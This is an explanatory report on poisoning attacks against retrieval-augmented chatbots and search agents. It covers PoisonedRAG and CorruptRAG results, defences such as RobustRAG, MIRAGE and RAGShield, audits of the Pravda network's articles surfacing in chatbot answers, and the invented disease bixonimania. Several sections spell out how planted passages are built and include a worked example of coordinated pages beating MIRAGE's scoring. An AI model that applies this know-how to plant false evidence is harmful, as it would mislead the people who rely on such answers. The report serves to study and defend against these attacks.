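Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two halves. The first half echoes the question and gets the text retrieved. The second is a false passage of about 30 words, written by another language model to support the chosen answer. The attacker did not need to see the database, the retriever or the answering model. Planting each half alone on one set of questions, Natural Questions, showed what each contributed:

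| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved texts that were planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| First half only | 100% | 3% |
| Second half only | 48% | 69% |
| Both halves | 96% | 97% |

The main experiment used three databases of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, taken from Wikipedia and the web. For each database, the researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 then gave that wrong answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions, respectively. Across the eight models tested, the rate was between 88 and 99 percent. An operator would have had trouble noticing, because the planted texts turned up for only 0.3 percent of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers.

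These rates are a little too high because a program counted any reply containing the wrong answer as a success. One such reply said the wrong answer was true in an alternate universe, then gave the right one. When the researchers read the replies themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 percent.

The larger gap between the experiment and a real attack is that the researchers put their texts straight into the database. They argue that editing a few Wikipedia articles would be enough, and cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that 6.5 percent of articles could be poisoned in time for a dump. If each edit has that chance and the edits succeed or fail independently, an attacker who makes five has about a 29 percent chance of getting at least one into the dump. Posting pages on the open web avoids this problem, but the pages have to rank well in a search engine.

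### One, three or five planted passages

Suppose Marlow Bay's fourth well holds 14 micrograms of lead per litre, and someone has published pages that give the figure as 4. A resident asks a chatbot about the well, and the system retrieves five passages. The table below shows how a system that follows the majority would answer if every genuine passage gives the true figure. The last column shows how often PaLM 2 gave the planted answer in Zou and colleagues' tests, across their three sets of questions.

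| Planted passages | Votes for 14 and for 4 | Majority answer | PaLM 2 gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 to 1 | 14 | 44–54% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 to 3 | 4 | 78–84% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 to 5 | 4 | 99–100% |

A majority rule would withstand one planted passage out of five, or even two, but the model gave the planted answer about half the time when there was only one. It reads all five passages together and does not count how many support each answer. Some genuine passages may also not answer the question. One can discuss Marlow Bay's water without mentioning the fourth well, whereas the planted passage answers directly. If only one genuine passage gives the figure, one planted passage produces a tie and two produce a false majority.

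Retrieving more passages helps less than one would expect. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50, of which about five were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41 percent of the questions from one set. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question and still outperformed earlier attacks. A single text can work because nothing makes the model take into account how many other texts disagree with it.

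### When the database holds more correct text

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard sets of questions. They also made two larger versions of each database, one with a medium number of added texts that contain the correct answer and one with a large number. The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded.

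| Attack and question set | Original database | Medium enlargement | Large enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG (AK version), Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG (AK version), MS-MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The 62 percent for PoisonedRAG is well below the 97 percent that Zou and colleagues reported for the same questions, but the teams scored answers differently, with Zhang and colleagues using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The fall from left to right is more informative than the starting level. The added texts compete with the planted ones for the same few places, so the retriever picks fewer planted texts, and more of the other retrieved texts contradict those it does pick.

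The table also contradicts the benchmark's summary, which names the AS version of CorruptRAG as an example of an attack that holds up in enlarged databases. On Natural Questions, that version fell from 89 percent to 14 and then to 0, while the AK version kept working.

These results suggest that the danger depends heavily on the subject. A false claim about a famous person competes with thousands of pages, but one about a well in a small town may compete with a single notice. Zhang and colleagues found that defences that only try to detect planted texts made almost no difference. Combining detection with changes to the prompt or the system worked best, but only partly stopped the attacks.

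Newer answering models did not remove the problem. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of three sets, with Wikipedia as the database. On PopQA, one of those sets, the model got 92 percent right with clean retrieval and 70 percent with no retrieval. When the database was poisoned using the strongest version of their attack that did not need access to the retriever, GPT-4o got 7 percent right, far worse than without searching.

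### Which design choices matter

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested all 432 combinations of seven design choices. These were the question set, the retriever, the number of passages retrieved (2, 3 or 5), passage length, passage overlap, the answering model, and whether the system searched one database or two. With two databases, one or both held planted texts. The test used 100 pairs of similar questions from two sets. A regression estimated how much each choice changed the attack's success rate with the others held fixed.

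| Change | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers instead of Meta's Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 points |
| Retriever follows links between related documents instead of matching keywords | −14.3 points |
| Retriever compares meanings instead of matching keywords | −7.3 points |
| Second database also holds planted texts | +6.2 points |
| System searches a second database | −4.4 points |

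Gpt-oss-120b was 8 points less likely than Llama 4 Scout to decline to answer, but also 8.8 points less likely to answer correctly, because it gave the planted answer more often. The length and overlap of passages had little effect on the results.

The advantage of the two better retrievers may be partly specific to this attack, because each planted text began with a sentence containing the original question, and a keyword retriever ranks text higher when it shares words with the question. Both retrievers also helped much more on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. The interaction between question set and retriever was the strongest in the analysis.

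Pereira and colleagues planted one text per question in each poisoned database. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by 9.2 points, because a longer list gave it more chances to appear. Zou and colleagues found that retrieving more passages reduced their attack's success, but the two results are consistent. Zou and colleagues' five planted texts usually filled the first five places, so any further passage was genuine.

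A clean second database added no new evidence, since it held the same genuine texts as the first. It still helped, because genuine passages then took up more of the list and pushed the planted one down. An attacker can do the same, and planting texts in both databases more than cancelled the benefit.

### Agents that search for themselves

Many current systems use an agent that writes its own searches, opens pages and searches again, so it can discover that a page is false. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested whether agents do this. The researchers built miniature internets in which they controlled every page, and put one false article at the top of the search results. Accuracy fell sharply in every frontier model they tested, although the truthful pages were freely available.

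The agents searched about as often as they did without the false article, so the contradiction did not prompt them to look further. Some settled on the first answer after very few searches and failed. Others searched many times but failed to combine what they found. All of them continued to report high confidence, so a user could not have used it to tell the wrong answers from the correct ones.

An attacker may not even need to make a false statement. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added factual evidence that was related to the question but did not answer it. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 pairings of a search agent with a test. On a test called XBench, Alibaba's agent Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 69.3 to 52.0 percent, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash started at 74.3 percent and lost only 3.3 points.

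The difference seems to come partly from which documents the agents opened. In 100 questions that the researchers examined closely, the added snippets always appeared in both agents' search results. Tongyi opened at least one of the added documents in 74 cases, and Gemini in 2. Checking the final answer for a planted claim would miss some of this damage, because the added evidence could change an assumption early in the search and lead the agent to look for the wrong thing.

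Both studies inserted their material directly into the search results. Getting a page to the top of a real search engine's results is harder, especially on subjects that many sites cover, though it is much easier when few pages answer the question.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which works like the majority rule in the Marlow Bay example. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. For short answers, this could be a simple vote. For longer ones, the system either asks the model to write a final answer from the keywords that recur across the separate answers, or combines the model's predictions for each next word.

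If the system answers separately from each of five passages, a single planted text can spoil only one of the five answers. The method is called certifiable because, for a given question, one can sometimes prove that nothing an attacker writes in that one passage would change the result. This is a stronger assurance than any test against known attacks, but it assumes that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages. The method also misses answers that no single passage contains, such as a comparison between two wells described on different pages.

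Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested RobustRAG outside that assumption by corrupting half of the retrieved passages. They scored long answers out of 100 for factual accuracy, using separate web searches to check each claim. With GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG averaged 49.8 over four question sets, compared with 53.9 for an undefended system. With the smaller model Qwen3-8B, RobustRAG scored 58.2 and the undefended system 46.6. These results do not refute the proof, which covers only a "small number" of corrupted passages, but an attacker who can publish one page can often publish many.

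### Checking whether the passages agree

MIRAGE, the defence that Eletter and colleagues propose, checks whether individual claims agree. It retrieves 20 passages, treats each sentence as a claim, and uses a small language model to judge whether a claim from one passage supports or contradicts a claim from another. It drops claims that fit badly with the others and passes the rest to the answering model as verified. If the remaining claims come from fewer than two web domains, or if more than 98 percent of the clear relations between them are contradictions, MIRAGE discards the search results and has the model answer from memory.

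The researchers tested it on 766 questions. To make corrupted passages, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite genuine ones with small errors, such as a changed date or an invented committee. These are GPT-4o-mini's average scores:

| Retrieved passages | Undefended | MIRAGE | No search at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 85.3 | 87.6 | 75.9 |
| Half corrupted | 53.9 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| All corrupted | 39.9 | 78.0 | 75.9 |

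When half the passages were corrupted, MIRAGE recovered almost all of the lost performance. When all of them were corrupted, it never accepted the search results, so its score of 78.0 reflects the model's memory and a more cautious prompt rather than an ability to find the truth.

The test suits MIRAGE, which assumes that true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the corrupted passages one at a time, so one passage might move an event to 1950 and another to a different city. The assumption fails when someone repeats the same false figure across passages. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat coordinated misinformation as trustworthy.

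The scoring formula shows how this would happen in Marlow Bay. MIRAGE gives each claim this score:

score = ln(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × trust in the domain + 0.3 × search relevance

Trust is 0.8 for a .gov address and 0.5 for a .com address. Suppose the utility reports 14 micrograms on a .gov page that no other page repeats, and an attacker reports 4 on two .com pages that support each other. If all three pages are equally relevant, the utility's claim scores 0 for support, 0.40 for trust and 0.30 for relevance, a total of 0.70. Each planted claim scores 0.69 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.24.

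MIRAGE then chooses the set of claims with the highest total score. Each pair that agrees adds at most one point, and each pair that conflicts subtracts at most one. Keeping all three claims gives 1.24 + 1.24 + 0.70 + 1 − 2 = 2.18. Dropping one of the planted claims gives 0.94, and dropping the utility's claim gives 3.48, so MIRAGE drops the utility's claim. Because the two planted pages are on different domains and agree with each other, the system accepts them and passes 4 micrograms to the model as a verified figure.

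MIRAGE also searches for evidence against its leading claims, but this would not help the utility. It would find that the utility's page contradicts the two planted pages and penalise all three.

### Why one author can supply the agreement

Agreement between sources adds evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a typical page is right four times out of five, and a reader has no other reason to favour either of two possible answers. If three authors independently give the same answer, the odds that it is right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If one author wrote all three pages, the odds are only 4 to 1, and much worse if that author set out to deceive. The pages may look the same in both cases.

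Before language models, writing many versions of a false claim took work, and forgers who copied their text instead could be caught by the duplicates. Zou and colleagues tested whether removing duplicates would stop their attack by hashing every text in the database with SHA-256 and deleting the copies. The success rates did not change, because the language model had worded each planted text differently. Each text took fewer than three requests to GPT-4 on average. Detecting awkward writing did not work either, since the texts were fluent.

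A filter that compares meanings instead of exact words would catch more planted texts, but it would also remove genuine pages that agree with one another. MIRAGE counts domains instead of pages, but an attacker can get around this by buying more domains.

Web pages can stop being independent sources even when no one intends to deceive. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) models a web in which people use language models to combine existing search results into new articles. The researchers collected the top ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had a model write new pages from random combinations of them. If one of the original pages contains an error, several of the new ones may repeat it, and a system that counts pages will mistake the repeated error for a consensus. A language model that compared the original pages with reference answers judged only 52 percent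 of them correct.

To tell whether pages are independent, a system therefore needs information from outside their text, such as who owns each site, when each page first appeared, or which page the others took their figure from. Archived copies can help show when a page first appeared, but an attacker who starts early enough will have an archived history too.

### Admitting only documents of verified origin

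A document's origin may show whether to trust it when its wording cannot. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this idea to US government chatbots that answer questions about taxes and benefits. Before a document enters the database, the system checks a digital signature over its hash, source and date. It rejects documents whose signature is missing or forged, and ranks the rest partly by a trust level, from 1.0 for federal law and the *Federal Register* down to 0.1 for unsigned or old material.

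An employee with a valid key can still sign a false document, so RAGShield also compares each new document with those already in the collection. It flags a document that differs from an authoritative one on the same subject, that no other document supports, or that is an outlier for its topic.

Patil tested RAGShield on 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Attacks by outsiders, forgers and employees who added documents all failed, whereas 8 to 13 percent succeeded without any defence. In another test, an employee changed one number in each of 20 documents already in the database. These attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time, because RAGShield examines documents only when they arrive. Patil proposes recording each document's hash and checking it again later, which is the fixity check that archives use.

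The test provides less evidence about signatures than the headline result suggests. Attacks by employees succeeded as often with signatures alone as with no defence. The comparison with existing documents stopped every attack in the main test, even with signature checking switched off. Patil also simulated the signatures with a simpler method, and the database was far smaller than those in Zou and colleagues' study.

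A formula in Patil's analysis is more optimistic than the evidence allows. It caps an outsider's success rate at (1 − *p*) times the undefended rate, where *p* is the share of documents with valid signatures. By that formula, signing 90 percent of a database would cut the success rate to at most a tenth of the undefended rate. But Zou and colleagues needed only five planted texts among millions, so accepting even a few new unsigned documents could let an attack through. Signing gives nearly complete protection only if the system refuses every new unsigned document.

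Refusing unsigned documents excludes a great deal of honest text. The US Government Publishing Office signs the *Federal Register*, but Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system. Most web pages have none either. For unsigned documents, RAGShield checks only the web address and limits their trust score to 0.5. But it requires 0.6 for financial questions and 0.8 for legal and medical ones, so it would ignore a genuine agency page about a benefit or a drug until somebody signed it. People who need that information would get a refusal or an answer based on other, signed documents.

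Origin is also a poor guide when the official source is wrong. Suppose the Marlow Bay utility signs a notice reporting 4 micrograms, and a resident obtains the laboratory's report, which shows 14, through a public records request. RAGShield's scale scores agency publications at 0.8 and released records at 0.3, so for a health question the system would use the utility's notice and ignore the laboratory report.

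## The Pravda network's articles in chatbot answers

Most researchers who tested attacks on RAG systems put their false texts straight into a database or a list of search results. The people behind the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, have to get theirs in through the open web. Audits of chatbots that might cite these sites therefore better show how well planting false text works outside the laboratory.

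### Who runs the network and how much it publishes

The sites copy and machine-translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and do no reporting of their own. They are separate from the older site Pravda.ru. VIGINUM (2024), the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, first described the network under the name Portal Kombat. It attributed the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst also found technical links to TigerWeb, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025, but the sites kept operating, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*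 (2026).

Counts of the sites differ because the operators keep moving them to new addresses and redirecting the old ones. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, found 182 domains and subdomains but only 97 distinct sites. CheckFirst now counts 88 websites in 47 languages and more than 15 million articles.

Most reports repeat the figure of 3.6 million articles a year, which comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Its researchers picked ten sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours. The average was 213.4 articles, and the totals ranged from 3 on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site. They scaled this up to 20,273 articles every two days, which is the average times 95, although the report gives the multiplier as 97,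 which would produce about 20,700. One site supplied more than half of the sample, so a different ten could easily have halved or doubled the estimate. The researchers think the estimate is too low, because the site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours and was not in the sample.

CheckFirst later replaced the estimate with a count taken from the sites' own web interface. Its first count was more than 3.7 million articles, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, so the estimate was at least the right order of magnitude. Many of these articles are copies or translations of one another, so the number of different texts must be much smaller.

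### Sites that hardly anyone reads

The American Sunlight Project argued that the operators built the sites mainly for crawlers. The sites have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling often fails. Machine translation leaves mistakes such as "BRIKS" for BRICS. In December 2024 the site aimed at the United States had 955 visits, averaging 29 seconds each, and the network's median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. VIGINUM had already found that the operators optimised their pages for search engines. The American Sunlight Project called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that language models will repeat it.

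John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who runs fake news sites for the Kremlin's benefit, described this aim openly at a roundtable there in January 2025, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but there is no report that he runs the Pravda network.

The sites' design is weaker evidence of an intent to influence chatbots than it looks. The American Sunlight Project itself lists two other motives that would fit: reaching as many people as possible with a claim, and making it seem true by repeating it in several places. A contractor whose client judged it by the number of articles would also build something like this. The report counts the network's start in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, as further evidence. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022,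 when few people outside the industry had used a chatbot.

### NewsGuard's 450 answers

The most widely quoted audit is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per story. One asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed that it was true, and one was written as if by a user who wanted to produce disinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 percent of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no real answer in the rest.

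When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact, though the app had never been available in Ukraine. Four said that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a claim based on a staged video.

The audit doesn't show that an ordinary user would get a false answer a third of the time, because a third of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the neutral ones. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the story "only with a caveat urging caution". A chatbot can pick up a false story from many places, and only 56 answers, or 12 percent, linked to the network's articles. Some of those answers were debunking them. NewsGuard's statement that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated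 in the outputs of Western AI systems" goes far beyond this evidence, since the chatbots cited only 92 different articles.

### Claims that nobody else has covered

In April 2025 four researchers repeated the exercise with different questions and stricter scoring. They gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, in four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review). They used the ordinary web versions, which determined automatically whether to search (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Additional methodological details appendix for “LLMs grooming or data voids?”*).

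Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, confirmed a false claim. By the published percentages, Gemini gave 14 of them. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited the Pravda network, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four used the citation to support the claim. The kind of prompt made a large difference:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers that cited the network |
|---|---|---|
| Three claims that major media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
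| Five prompts adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Five obscure claims taken from the network's own articles | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search finds little or nothing from reliable sources. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim about a laboratory in Armenia may find only the site that invented or copied it. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited the network in response to all kinds of prompts.

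That last step is doubtful. A search engine ranks the network's articles against everything else on the subject, so even a very successful flood of articles would show up mainly on subjects with few other sources, as planted texts did in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and does not aim at these gaps, but when operators publish millions of articles, some will fill gaps without being aimed at them. Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate grooming as problems that both occur, which fits the evidence better than choosing one.

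The study also can't explain most of the false answers it found. Seventeen of the 21 did not rely on a link to the network. In those cases, the chatbots may have used other sources, learned the claim in training, made something up, or agreed with the prompt.

### Larger audits and different rates

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, summarise the largest audit so far, which they published in December in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10 percent of answers matched Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for questions from ordinary news. When the models did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Gemini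 never cited Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin claims, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them, so no model was best on every measure.

Two other audits in 2026 reported much higher rates. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned outlet that the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created. According to InternetUA's report of July 2026, about one answer in six supported the claims, another 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them. The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates sites for disinformation, deliberately built its questions on data voids for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their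 answers.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories, with some prompts asking for disinformation | 450 | Repeated the story, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on false claims | 416 | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | Supported the claim | about 17% |
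| GDI | Claims with almost no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeated the claim, corrected or not | about 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes and ordinary news | nearly 90,000 | Matched a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

Differences in scoring explain a good part of the spread in these rates. GDI reported that Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of its repetitions, and Mistral in 48 percent. Counting only those repetitions lowers the rates from about 70 percent to about 20 percent for Claude and 34 percent for Mistral. A user is not badly misled by an answer saying that Russia's defence ministry claims to have taken a village and that nobody has confirmed it.

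The remaining difference comes mostly from the choice of questions. Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. But a small sample makes a rate less certain, not higher, and the audit with 416 answers reported the lowest rate. Their stronger criticism, in the abstract of *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, is that earlier audits chose their questions by opaque procedures. The large audit is the best guide to what people asking about Ukraine will usually see. GDI's audit is a reasonable guide to the worst case, a question about something that only one side has written about.

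A chatbot's answers also vary by chance. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from a denial to an unqualified yes. GDI says Russia had not taken the village.

Language is the least studied factor. The network publishes in 47 languages, but Alyukov and colleagues tested only English, and reliable coverage is probably thinner in most of the others. In a separate audit using questions about voting in the 2026 US elections, Greene and Shapiro found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish.

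### Traces in training data

Most of this concerns what chatbots find when they search, but the network's articles may also reach models through training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 pages from the English-language site in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its addresses that crawlers can follow, which makes its pages easy to collect. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single crawl of two billion, they would make up 0.002 percent of it before any filtering.

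DFRLab concludes that this will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its tests are less clear. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could continue it. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The test can't be run on most of the Pravda network's articles because they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

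### What developers have said and done

NewsGuard withheld the results for individual chatbots, so its audit put little pressure on any one company. After the Demos audit, Mistral said it took disinformation extremely seriously and kept improving its detection. OpenAI said ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content. Neither reply, as summarised by InternetUA, mentions blocking particular sites. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes a Reporters Without Borders test which found that in September 2026 most chatbots still gave users access to material from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has banned since 2022.

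GDI tested blocking as a remedy on Claude, using a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show any difference. NewsGuard had predicted something like this, since the network adds new domains and its stories also exist on the sites it copies.

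Filling the gaps with reliable material may work better. In November 2025 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social and Azov stories and linked to fact-checkers. The developers may have improved their systems, but by then the chatbots could also find NewsGuard's audit and the fact-checks. Publishers are meanwhile widening these gaps. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, points out that leading newspapers usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China and other countries is free.

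### Links on Wikipedia

A planted article can also gain credibility when a trusted page cites it. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links from 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages to 162 of the network's sites. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together almost four fifths of the total. The English edition had 133 and the French 28.

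DFRLab describes the links as strategic and suggests coordination, but it does not identify who added them. Many pointed to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site, and supported biographies or accounts of local politics. In the Ukrainian edition the pages often documented Russian military losses, which would be odd for a Kremlin campaign to promote. Some editors probably needed a source for a local event and took the one they found, as a chatbot does in a data void. A link also isn't always an endorsement. DFRLab studied 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X, and most of those that linked to the network did so to expose a falsehood.

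DFRLab does not report what Wikipedia's editors did about the links. According to European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*, English Wikipedia banned two other pro-Kremlin sites, SouthFront and News Front, in December 2019 after a single editor proposed it, and experienced editors then deleted most of the references to them. But a ban by English Wikipedia alone would leave the links in the Russian and Ukrainian editions in place.

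The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* warns that citation on Wikipedia probably increases the network's influence, because readers regard Wikipedia as authoritative. Training chatbots on Wikipedia could strengthen this effect, because software that extracts an article's plain text may keep a claim but drop its footnote, which was the only sign of where the claim came from.

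### What an archived copy adds

Most of the network's newer sites are subdomains of news-pravda.com, so registration records give the same creation date for all of them. The American Sunlight Project therefore recommends using web archives to trace when each one appeared. Its report cites Wayback Machine snapshots of several sites from January 2025. These snapshots are good evidence that the network was serving those pages then, even if the operators later delete the pages.

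A snapshot of an article about Volnoye would likewise prove only that the article existed, not who held the village. But a reader who follows a footnote to it sees the Internet Archive's address and toolbar above the text, and may assume that a librarian chose the page, when anyone could have saved it with Save Page Now. The footnote would keep working even after the network's site went offline. A filter that checks only the domain would also let the copy through, because its domain is web.archive.org.

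Deleting the snapshots would destroy evidence that researchers rely on. It would be better for Wikipedia and AI developers to check the original address, which appears in full inside a Wayback Machine link, against their lists of banned sites. That doesn't work for Archive.today's short links, such as the one the American Sunlight Project cites for an X account in the network, because they contain a few random characters instead of the original address.

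## Invented records cited as evidence

Chatbots also cite papers and archive files that don't exist. In a footnote, these references look like references to planted records, such as pages published by the Pravda network. Readers can open a planted record and decide whether to believe it, but to reject an invented reference they have to establish that the record doesn't exist, which is hard once other documents have copied the reference.

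### A disease called bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. A post about how many people suffer from it appeared on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. Her team also published a second blog post and two preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how a chatbot could turn a loose mention online into a diagnosis.

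Anyone who read the preprints carefully would have recognized them as fake. Osmanovic Thunström translates the name of their lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in "advanced trickery". Other signs take a little knowledge to spot. The trial's "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and the volunteers had skin types Q and Z on a scale that has only six numbered types. Three of the nine references had the word bixonimania in their titles, and two of those were dated 2023, before Osmanovic Thunström's team had published the word anywhere.

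In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen.

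She attributes this mainly to training data, particularly Common Crawl, but the dates fit live search better. The answers came within weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually take months to train and release a model. The difference matters because a bad page is much easier to remove from search results than from a trained model.

Neither account gives the number of questions the team asked or the share of answers that were wrong, so the experiment shows that chatbots can repeat an obvious fake but not how often they do. Some of the questions also used the disease's name, and models sometimes treat an invented name as real even when it appears nowhere. The answers to questions that started from symptoms are therefore better evidence that the planted pages caused the errors. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked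 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer that the species was unknown. A third of the 11,399 answers treated the species as real, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 92 percent for a small Llama model.

### From a preprint to a journal

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published that November in the peer-reviewed medical journal Cureus, reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Severe cases averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild ones. The paper used an invented disease to help explain this real finding. It called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", and cited a source for it. None of the patients had pink eyelids, the supposed sign of bixonimania.

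Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more confident because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the disease. That is plausible, but she does not compare chatbots' answers from before and after the citation.

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. Its editor-in-chief cited three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and said the journal no longer had confidence in the work. Banchhor and colleagues disagreed with the decision. Nature reported the experiment on 7 April, and three days later the preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, which had been online for 23 months, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots then began to give correct answers, probably because a search for the disease's name now finds reports of the experiment as well as the fake paper.

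The Wayback Machine still has a 16 January 2026 snapshot of the first preprint, taken before the preprint was withdrawn, so a reader who follows an old footnote to it will see no notice that the disease is imaginary.

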